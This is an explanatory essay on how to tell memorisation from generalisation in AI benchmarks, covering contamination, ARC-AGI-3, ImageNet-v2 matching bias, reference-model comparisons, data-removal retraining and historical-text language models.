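An unsolved mathematical problem offers the same protection as a future event only if someone knows that it is unsolved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature, which is useful, but the announcement had presented them as new mathematics.

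Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) discusses AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP from Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026. This conjecture, from the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Mathematicians know efficient ways to calculate the determinant of larger grids, but the new proofs show that no comparably efficient method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent.

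The next day, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Sophie Huiberts describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The conjecture says that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners of a polyhedron, even in very high dimensions. Specialists had studied both conjectures for decades. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified versions of both results.

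These models can't have recalled a finished solution, because specialists had been unable to find one. The checks in Lean also rule out a proof that only looks convincing. But the models may have combined methods and partial results from their training data. Human mathematicians do this too, and finding the right combination can be the hardest part of the work, so this is no reason to dismiss the achievement.

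We learn much less from such a proof about how often the model succeeds. If each attempt at a problem had a 1% chance of working, 500 independent attempts would produce at least one proof more than 99% of the time, and an automatic checker could find it among the failures. Most ordinary tasks have no such checker, and the user may want only one answer. OpenAI's success in mathematics is therefore compatible with Kelly and colleagues' estimate that GPT-6.2 Astra would pass all the repeated tries on only 92.4% of simple tasks.

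A fixed list of problems gives better evidence about reliability because failures count too. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses research problems whose solutions people have found but not yet published. In June 2026, the best of four AI systems solved 6 out of 10 (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Nature). This was before the release of GPT-6.

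The same test shows how much known methods can matter when the answers are new. In *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese news report based on Nature's, Wang Fang (王方, 2026) reports the view of Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team. Williams thought the subjects of the unsolved problems and the ideas in their proofs were further from the published literature, but not that the problems were necessarily harder than the others. Several models also adapted earlier solutions to similar problems, sometimes copying whole sentences from papers without citing them.

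In October 2026, First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* gave each system one attempt at each of ten new problems. About 30 experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, and scored correctness and attribution separately. Separate scores help distinguish a correct proof from an original one, although a grader can still miss a source that the system doesn't cite.

### Games invented to be new

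Testers can also invent tasks that resemble nothing in ordinary training data. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 by the non-profit ARC Prize, is a set of abstract video games without instructions. Players have to work out what each action does and what counts as winning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, reports that people can solve every game, based on tests with about 500 members of the public.

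When the benchmark launched, the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with software adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Model, with its 2026 release | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
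|---|---|---|
| Leading models at the launch in March | Under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, a model can carry only its written notes from one step to the next. The adapted set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses older material when the record gets too long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low official score to the loss of its reasoning after every action. The same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*.

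The difference of about 30 points between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores is therefore weak evidence about whether the games resembled its training data. The standard set-up may add an auxiliary demand, since the model has to decide what to write down. It may also expose a reliance on earlier reasoning, if OpenAI trained the model mostly with that reasoning available. ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard set-up makes it easier to compare companies' models, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it.

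A change of set-up can't explain the whole improvement, because scores on the standard set-up also rose, from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September. With the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of the levels. The obvious explanation is that the newer models are better at exploring unfamiliar games and working out their rules, but developers had also had six months to prepare.

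### How a new test becomes familiar

Developers can practise on ARC-AGI-3's public games and learn its format without seeing the hidden ones. ARC Prize encourages this. It ran a contest for systems built to play the games and gave prizes midway through for the best open-source entries. Tufa Labs won the first of these prizes with The Duck, which treats each game as a programming problem and uses a small language model to write and run code.

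*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a later entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The entry uses the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next without internet access. Its agents try a few actions at a time to test an idea about the rules, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, though one of the selected entries used parameters further trained by reinforcement learning.

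For comparison, ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 5.81% for an October version of the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The comparison is rough because the models differ and the two scores may come from different sets of games. Even so, a system designed for this kind of game can apparently do much better than a general model given little help. The specialized system must still discover the rules of each hidden game, so its success doesn't come from recall. But its designers already know that the games are turn-based, follow fixed rules and have a goal to find. The same design might not help in unfamiliar situations that lack those features.

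Keeping the scored tasks secret doesn't remove this advantage. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisation reports top scores only on hidden tasks, to reduce overfitting and contamination. Even so, the winning contest score on the hidden tasks of the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). A developer could also generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. High scores on the hidden games might then reflect shallow generalisation, even if no hidden game had leaked. Outsiders can't tell how much of this kind of training GPT-6 or GPT-6.2 received.

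ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not regard it as proof of artificial general intelligence. It points out that the games have a narrow format and predictable rules, unlike most real situations. Scores from the first days of a new test are less likely to reflect preparation for it, but they can underestimate a model that has trouble with the controls or the software around it. To measure how well the newest models handle unfamiliar games, a tester would need a format that developers had not prepared for and an easy practice game to check that each model could use the controls.

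## Matching difficulty and measuring the drop

A new test can lower every model's score just because its items are harder, and even careful matching may not prevent this. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was for years the leading test of image recognition, models did much worse on the new version. A reanalysis traced most of the drop to how the researchers had matched the new images to the old ones.

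### The rebuilding of ImageNet

ImageNet's creators gathered photographs of 1,000 kinds of object from the web and paid people to pick out the correct ones. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) asked whether the models had adapted to those particular images. They collected new photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site the original team had also used, and chose uploads from about the same period.

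The researchers also needed the new images to be as easy to recognise as the old ones. Online workers looked at grids of 48 images, which always included some of the original test images, and selected every image that showed a named object. At least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. For each kind of object, the researchers then chose ten new images with about the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals. For instance, if 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, they chose four new goldfish pictures from that range.

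Accuracy on the 10,000 new images, now called ImageNet-v2, was 11.8 points lower on average. Chance can't explain this drop, because the margin of error for a test of that size is at most about 1 point either way. Tuning to the old images also seemed an unlikely cause, because it should have made the newest models improve less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.11 extra points on the new one, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have lowered every model's score by about the same amount.

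They also built two easier test sets from the same pool of photographs. Compared with the original test, the models scored 3.2 points lower on a set limited to images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher on a set of the ten most frequently selected images of each object. A seemingly minor sampling choice could turn a large drop into a small gain, even though the labels were correct in all three sets.

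### How noisy matching selects harder items

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes a flaw in the matching. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how easy an image is. The researchers illustrate the problem with a pile of trick coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same record as the trick coins, but they will land heads only about five times in the next ten flips.

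The original ImageNet pictures had already been screened for quality, while the Flickr pool contained many unclear or irrelevant ones. A high selection frequency was therefore more likely to be due to chance for a Flickr picture than for an original. As a result, matching on the workers' votes selected Flickr pictures that seemed as easy as the originals but were harder on average.

Engstrom and colleagues use a simple model to show how this works. Let an image's true easiness be the share of all possible workers who would select it. They describe its spread with a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, which has a mean of α ÷ (α + β). The Flickr pool follows Beta(α, β), and the original images follow Beta(α + 1, β), which is shifted towards easier images. If n workers judge each image, the matched set is a mixture of the two:

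n/(n + α + β) × original distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × pool distribution

Suppose α and β are both 2 and ten workers judge each image. The mean easiness is 0.50 in the pool and 0.60 among the originals. The matched set is 10/14 original distribution and 4/14 pool distribution, so its mean easiness is

(10/14 × 0.60) + (4/14 × 0.50) = 0.57

The tester wanted the matched images to have a mean easiness of 0.60. In this model, a pool image that k of the ten workers select has an expected easiness of (2 + k)/14. With eight votes that is 0.71, compared with 0.73 for an original image with eight votes. The matched images get six votes on average, as the originals do, so their mean easiness is (2 + 6)/14, or 0.57. With 40 workers the mean would be 0.59, and it would approach 0.60 as the number of workers grew.

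To see whether this had happened with ImageNet-v2, Engstrom and colleagues showed images from both sets to 40 new workers each. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones. The new workers selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Both figures were higher, probably because the second team accepted only workers with good records, but the new images now appeared harder than the originals. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on the first team's data with five workers per image instead of ten. The drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as it should if noise is the cause.

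They then estimated how models would score on new images that were truly as easy as the originals. Reweighting the images by the 40 workers' votes cut the drop to 5.7 points. Since those votes are noisy too, the researchers also fitted a statistical model of the true selection frequencies. This reduced the estimated drop from 11.7 points (plus or minus 1.0) to 3.6 (plus or minus 1.5). About 70% of the drop therefore came from a difference in difficulty that the matching was supposed to remove.

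The remaining 3.6 points may not come from tuning or training data, because the original images may still have been easier in ways the correction missed. Two groups of workers, several years apart, had approved the original images, while only the later group had approved the new ones. Some workers also select images more readily than others, which adds noise that the statistical model leaves out.

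Tests of language models can go wrong in the same way. A tester might write many new questions and keep those that a few people, or a few runs of a reference model, solve about as often as the old ones. If the candidates are harder overall than the old questions, the final test will be too hard and the measured drop too large. If they are easier, the drop will be too small. The tester can detect the problem by giving both sets to solvers who weren't used to select the questions, as in the timed comparison of GSM1k with GSM8K.

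### How much of a drop could be luck

Even on two equally hard tests, a model's scores will differ somewhat by chance. For separate sets of n₁ and n₂ questions, on which a model scores p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the drop is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,319 old questions and 74% on 1,205 new ones, the sizes of GSM8K's test set and GSM1k. The standard error of the 6-point drop is about 1.7 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7 to 9.3 points. With 50 questions in each set, the standard error would be about 8.4 points, and the interval would run from a gain of about 10 points to a drop of about 22. A tester needs about 770 questions in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 6-point drop at these scores.

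Testers need fewer questions if each new one is a version of an old one, because they can compare the model's answers pair by pair. If, out of 200 pairs, the model gets 20 questions right only in the old version and 8 right only in the new version, the drop is 12 out of 200, or 6 points again. But its standard error is 2.6 points instead of the 4.2 given by the formula for separate sets, because most pairs have the same result in both versions and so add little uncertainty.

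Large numbers of similar questions can make a result look more certain than it is. A model that misunderstands a template may fail all fifty versions of it, so they should not be counted as fifty independent questions. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) gives an example from speech recognition, using recordings of many speakers in 50 languages. The researchers simulated new test sets by redrawing the speakers 5,000 times, and in 201 of 210 pairs of models the leader stayed ahead in at least 97.5% of the draws. When they redrew the languages as well, this was true of only 183 pairs. A tester who wants to generalise to new templates should likewise redraw whole templates.

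Bean and colleagues recommend statistical methods for comparing models, but even a very large sample can't correct for harder questions.

### Comparison with a reference model

To allow for a difference in difficulty, a tester can measure the drop of a reference model that has not seen the original test and subtract it from the suspect model's drop. If the suspect model loses 6 points and the reference model loses 2, 4 points remain to be explained. This difference is less certain than either drop. If each drop has a standard error of 1.7 points and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the 4 points could be due to chance.

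Subtraction works best when the two models have similar original scores. In this invented example they don't:

| | Original score | Shifted score | Drop in points | Share of score lost | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 85% | 75% | 10 | 12% | 0.64 |
| Reference model | 30% | 27% | 3 | 10% | 0.15 |

In points, the suspect model lost over three times as much as the reference model. As a share of the original score, the losses are almost the same. The last column uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. On this scale, the suspect model lost over four times as much.

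Log-odds are useful because the same increase in difficulty lowers some models' scores by more percentage points than others. A model that scores 50% only just solves many of the questions, and it fails many of these when the test gets slightly harder. A model at 95% solves most questions easily, and a model at 5% has few correct answers to lose. A fall of 0.5 in log-odds lowers these three scores to about 38%, 92% and 3%.

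Recht and colleagues derive a similar pattern from a model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. They use the probit scale, which comes from the normal distribution and behaves much like log-odds. For models with original accuracies from 21% to 83%, a straight line fit the relationship between old and new ImageNet scores better on this scale than in percentage points.

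In the invented example, if the shifted test lowered the suspect model's log-odds by 0.15, as it did the reference model's, the suspect's score would fall from 85% to about 83%, leaving 8 points of its actual drop unexplained. But if the questions are multiple choice with four options, guessing alone gives 25%, so the reference model started only 5 points above chance and lost 3 of them. Once we remove the answers that each model could have guessed, the fall in log-odds is 0.69 for the suspect model and 0.96 for the reference model. This reverses the conclusion, which now depends on a few lucky or unlucky guesses by the reference model.

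Log-odds also describe memorisation no better than points do. A model that has memorised the answers to 10% of the questions, all of which it could not otherwise answer, will lose 10 points when those questions change, whatever its starting score. It is therefore safer to choose a reference model that scores about as well as the suspect model on the original test, well away from both chance and 100%, because the choice of scale then matters much less.

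### Effective robustness

Instead of relying on one reference model, researchers can test many models and plot each one's shifted score against its original score. They fit a line through the points and use it to predict how a model with a given original score should do on the shifted test. Effective robustness is the model's actual shifted score minus this prediction. According to the line for ImageNet-v2, for example,

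new score = 1.11 × original score − 20.2

A model that scores 80% on the original test should score 68.6% on the new one. If it scores 72%, its effective robustness is +3.4 points, even though its score dropped by 8 points.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) applied this measure to many image models. Most techniques meant to make models robust did not raise their accuracy on new datasets above what the line predicted. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions had trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set, though not every model with extra data did better than predicted.

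Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023) point out in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the measure can mislead when models have different training data. ImageNet's test photographs are in-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, but not for one like CLIP, which learned from captioned images on the web. Suppose the line fitted to ImageNet-trained models predicts that a model scoring 75% on ImageNet will score 60% on the out-of-distribution test, and a web-trained model scores 75% and 70%. The web-trained model appears to have a 10-point advantage. But if it would score 85% on images like those in its own training data, its drop from familiar to unfamiliar images is 15 points, the same as for the other models.

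Shi and colleagues propose predicting the shifted score from several original tests, which together cover the training data of all the models. When they did this, the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models shrank. Language models have the same problem, because their developers use different training data. A model may lie above the line because its ability is more general, because it trained less on material like the original test, or because it trained more on material like the shifted one. The line also hides any training-data effect that all the models share. If they had all memorised the same share of the answers, each would still lie close to the line.

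### Why the drop can peak in the middle

The size of a drop also depends on how hard the task is. *Quantifying Generalization Complexity for Large Language Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 models with SCYLLA, a program that generates new problems at five levels of complexity. The easiest level includes finding the smallest number in a list, harder levels include finding three or four numbers with a given sum, and the hardest includes planning the shortest route through a set of places. The levels reflect how quickly a standard algorithm's work grows as the input gets longer. The researchers kept the inputs short at every level because long inputs add difficulty of their own.

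The researchers couldn't inspect most of the models' training data, so they asked each model to write at least 10,000 examples of each task and treated the numbers in them as familiar. Most of these numbers were below 100. For the unfamiliar problems, they used lists of the same lengths filled with other numbers up to 9,999. Each set contained 256 problems.

For most models, the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar problems was small on easy tasks, grew as the tasks became more complex, and shrank again on the hardest ones, where both scores collapsed. OpenAI's o1-mini showed almost no gap at any level of complexity. The gap usually peaked on more complex tasks for larger models than for smaller ones. Qi and colleagues interpret the peak as the point where a model relies most on memorisation.

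The same pattern could appear even if unfamiliar numbers added the same difficulty at every level of complexity. A constant penalty of 1 in log-odds would lower a model's accuracy from 99% to 97% on an easy task, from 50% to 27% on a harder one and from 2% to under 1% on the hardest. The gap in percentage points would grow and then shrink even though the penalty stayed the same. A stronger model would reach 50% on a more complex task, so its largest gap would come at a higher level of complexity. The unfamiliar numbers also tended to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder. In addition, a model's own examples are only a rough guide to its training data.

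Their measure also counts any negative gap as zero, so chance can only increase it. A model that is right half the time on both kinds of problem would show an average gap of about 1.8 points on a single task with 256 problems in each set. Whatever the cause of the peak, a small gap is uninformative when both scores are near zero. Testers should therefore compare models at several levels of difficulty and report both scores as well as the gap.

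### Giving every model the same practice

Models can also differ in how well their training prepared them for the kind of task in a test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. For example, a developer might include many multiple-choice questions or choose training data that raises benchmark scores. This doesn't require test items to leak into the training data, and the researchers don't regard it as cheating.

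They compared 56 language models from before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to describe such practices. Newer models might score higher just because they used more computing power in training, so the researchers fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. The lead was about 7 points on the MMLU exam questions and 19 points on GSM8K.

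The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved a lot and newer ones only a little, so the newer models' lead was no longer statistically significant on either benchmark. Models also moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking of 56, and one moved by 21.

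Changing the question format gave more specific evidence about the cause of the newer models' lead. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Newer models had no significant lead under this method, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does. When the researchers scored MMLU by the first method, the newer models' lead on it disappeared. Since the questions were the same in both formats, memorised test items are unlikely to explain the lead. The newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions.

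An unfamiliar answer format adds an auxiliary demand to a shifted test, but giving the suspect and reference models equal practice can reduce its effect on their comparison. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), tested equal practice on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The researchers used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed on the models' ranking. Practice raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs.

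Practice may also teach the ability the test is meant to measure. A model that works through 600,000 mathematics problems probably learns some mathematics as well as the format, so equal scores afterwards don't prove that the models were equally able before. A user may also want to know what the current version can do without the extra training, which the score after practice doesn't measure.

The choice of practice material also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by over 16 points depending on the source. Their proposed method needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question to learn the format. It then practises on the test questions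 without their answers, and the training program rewards it for giving its most frequent answer over repeated tries.

Wang and Heckel used this method to compare a 7-billion-parameter base model with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned versions' published scores averaged 27 points higher, though part of that gap may reflect differences in how the teams ran their tests. After every model had practised, the average lead almost disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept an advantage. Models that practised on half of MATH500 did almost as well on the other half, so they had not simply learned answers to particular questions.

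Practice for an out-of-distribution test must not include the unfamiliar feature. A model that trains on thousands of sums in base 9 before a test in base 9 no longer faces an unfamiliar base. The tester can teach the answer format with other material, such as sums in base 10. In the experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, practice on multiple-choice questions from other sources was enough to remove the newer models' lead on the reformatted ARC and HellaSwag.

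## Removing data and training again

When testers change the questions and leave the model alone, they have to worry that the new questions are harder. Researchers who can train models of their own can keep the questions and change the training data instead. They train one model with the suspect material and one without it, then give both the same test:

effect of the data = score with the data − score without it

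Both models answer the same questions, so a harder test can't explain the gap between them. The model trained without the material is the reference model, and it should differ from the other only in lacking that material. The researchers give both models the same architecture, which is the layout of the calculations inside a model, and the same amount of computing in training. They also try to match the amount of data, because deleting examples leaves a model with less to learn from. They can replace the deleted examples with other material or cut the full training set to the same size.

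Removing suspect material from the training data and training the model again shows how much of its score depended on that material. Spiesberger and colleagues instead trained an existing model further on semantic duplicates, which shows how much such material can raise a score.

### CLIP without drawings

Models trained on ImageNet's photographs do badly on sketches and paintings of the same objects. CLIP, whose training images came from the web and included drawings as well as photographs, does much better. Many researchers took this as a sign that it could generalise from photographs to other styles, but it may have done better because it was trained on drawings.

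Some of the same researchers had tried removing data before LAION-Natural, the main study of this question. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that contains about 200 million once duplicates are removed. They deleted the images that most resembled those in the standard tests and trained CLIP on the rest. CLIP still did well, so recall of near-copies of test images could not be the main explanation. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later examined the remaining images and found that at least 6.4% were renditions, their term for sketches, paintings and other pictures with simplified textures, compared with at least 7.9% before the deletion. The deletion had therefore barely reduced domain contamination.

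To remove the whole domain, the researchers had to detect renditions automatically. They labelled 19,000 random images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether fine textures such as fur were still visible. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of them and used the rest to choose and test the best ones. Because letting a drawing through is worse than discarding a photograph, they set a strict threshold, at which 98% of the validation images accepted as natural really were. On a separate test set the figure was 95%, and the classifier rejected more than half of the genuine photographs. The filtering left 57 million images, which the researchers named LAION-Natural.

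Training on 57 million images instead of 200 million could lower accuracy by itself, so they also trained CLIP on a random 57 million images from the full collection. They made two more training sets by replacing some of the natural images with renditions, 13 million in one set and 16 million in the other. They also ran the classifiers on the test images, because some tests of drawings contained photographs. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

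| Training set, 57 million images each | Share of renditions | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | Close to zero | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | About 8–14% | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, 13 million replaced | 23% | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural images, 16 million replaced | 28% | 38.6% | 42.1% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them fell by more than half, while its accuracy on photographs rose slightly. On the original, uncleaned tests, this model scored 22.0% on renditions, compared with 40.7% for the model trained on random web images.

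In the mixed training sets, putting back renditions alone restored all of the lost accuracy, so the missing ambiguous images don't explain the loss. The comparison with the random sample couldn't show this by itself, because the filter had also removed tens of millions of ambiguous images, such as collages and pictures of text.

CLIP learned something from photographs that carries over to drawings, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of categories. However, a few renditions probably got past the filter and may have raised this score. In another experiment, the researchers added renditions to sets of natural images of different sizes. Models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy, so the photographs had taught them features that were also useful for drawings. CLIP's skill with drawings is therefore partly general,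 but much less so than its original scores suggested.

### New distortions for existing models

Researchers who can't retrain a model have to find inputs that even a web-sized training set is unlikely to contain. An older test, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise and similar damage to photographs. These distortions were new to models trained on ImageNet, but blurry pictures are common on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a photograph from tiny pictures of similar colours, and another turns it into bent vertical lines. The others shift horizontal bands sideways, cover the object with geometric shapes, paste patches of other images over it, or brighten and darken the photograph in a checkerboard pattern.

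Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that the images in LAION-C are further from web data than those in ImageNet-C. They easily found web images with blur and noise like ImageNet-C's. Models also did worse on LAION-C's distortions than on ImageNet-C's. Finally, by a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C was about 70 from the web images and ImageNet-C was about 40.

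None of this shows that the distortions were absent from the training data. Models could do worse because the new images are harder to recognise. The distance measure compares whole collections, so a set of only mosaics would be far from ordinary web images even if the web contained thousands of mosaics. The distortions are probably rare in training data, but without retraining the model, nobody can check whether removing the remaining examples would change its score.

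To see whether the images could be recognised at all, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on more than 336,000 distorted pictures. Its accuracy on the pasted patches rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, and on the vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%. Much of the information needed to identify the objects had therefore survived. (This model is no longer a fair subject for the test, since the distortions are now in its training data.)

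They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, in 11,400 trials altogether. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. On three of the distortions, the best models did about as well as the best people, though people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. On the shapes, the pasted patches and the checkerboard, the best models did far better than the best people. The comparison slightly favours the models, because it uses the best of 58 vision models but the best of only 19 people. People might also have done better with more time.

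Li and colleagues conclude that models really have become better at handling unexpected images. The human results support this, because a model that relied on familiar distortions should have fallen behind people on unfamiliar ones. But the models made different mistakes from people, and the researchers suspect that the models used the background, for example by recognising a boat from the water around it. Checking this would require a test on objects with misleading backgrounds.

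These results are consistent with the ones from LAION-Natural, because a model can cope well with strange damage to photographs and still need training on drawings to recognise them.

### A language model from 1930

Researchers can keep a whole field of knowledge out of a language model by training it only on text from before the field existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model in *Introducing talkie* with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. They chose this date because works from 1930 had just entered the public domain in the United States. The text includes books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web text, using the same architecture and amount of computing. Other researchers can download both models from talkie-lm's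 *talkie 13b* page to run their own comparisons.

Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so a model like talkie should never have seen a computer program. Levine and colleagues tested whether such models could learn to write one from examples. They trained pairs of old-text and modern models with increasing amounts of computing, then gave each model Python problems from the HumanEval benchmark, with several randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 tries at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any try worked.

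The models trained on old text did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with more training compute. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a slightly altered copy of an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

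Levine and colleagues say this suggests that the model understood inverse functions. It may have, since mathematics books from before 1931 explain them. But a model that copies an example and makes small random changes could also make the right change within 100 tries. A tester could separate these explanations by comparing how often the model changes the sign when the task calls for an inverse and when it doesn't.

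The modern twin also had higher average scores on standard benchmarks, although the two models did similarly well in language understanding and arithmetic. The gap was clearest on knowledge questions, but many of these were about things that nobody in 1930 could have known. When the researchers removed such questions, the gap in knowledge scores shrank by about half, so a large part of talkie's apparent weakness came from the choice of questions. The remaining gap could mean that models learn less about the benchmark topics from old text, or that talkie's training data was of lower quality.

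### Three flaws in the experiment

Levine and colleagues report that some later facts leaked into the training data. They had filtered the collection with a program that detects anachronistic phrases, but talkie can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from misdated modern documents, or from introductions and footnotes that later editors added to old books. A stray page about programming would undermine the Python test more than a footnote about the war would.

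Poor transcription is a second problem. All the old text came from paper, and the software that reads scanned pages makes many mistakes. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on machine-read and human-typed versions of the same old texts. With equal computing power, models trained on the machine-read text reached only 30% of the performance of those trained on the human-typed text. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie's modern twin was trained on text that was originally digital, so its data was cleaner as well as newer. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts.

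The third flaw affects only the version of talkie that people can chat with. Its first practice conversations came from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. In the next stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers, and the last stage used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. These modern models can pass on modern habits. After similar training, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie began to answer in the style of internet list articles.

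Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to avoid modern influence at this stage. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. In its practice conversations, nearly every word of an answer had to appear in the old document it was based on. Claude still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them.

Luo and colleagues also measured leakage in several historical models, using questions about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for none of those after it. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, its answers showed knowledge of 53.3% of the earlier events and 0.9% of the later ones. Leakage seems small, although a model that recalls only a third to a half of the events before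 its cutoff would also fail to recall many that had leaked.

TypewriterLM had leaks too, and the researchers traced two of them to their source. Library records for journals often give the year the series began, so a much later volume of an old journal could pass the date filter. The model learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 this way.

### When the test favours one model

Both models in a retraining experiment take the same test, but it may be more familiar to one of them. Luo and colleagues showed this with HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They kept scenes, such as cooking and fishing, that did not depend on modern life, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of them in the prose style of around 1800.

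| Model | Training text | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Modern | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Modern | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | Before 1931 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | Before 1914 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

The rewriting lowered the scores of both modern models and raised those of the historical ones, although talkie's change was too small to be statistically significant. A change in difficulty alone should have moved all the scores in the same direction. Qwen3-4B's lead over talkie shrank from 15 points to less than 2, so most of that lead depended on the style of the questions.

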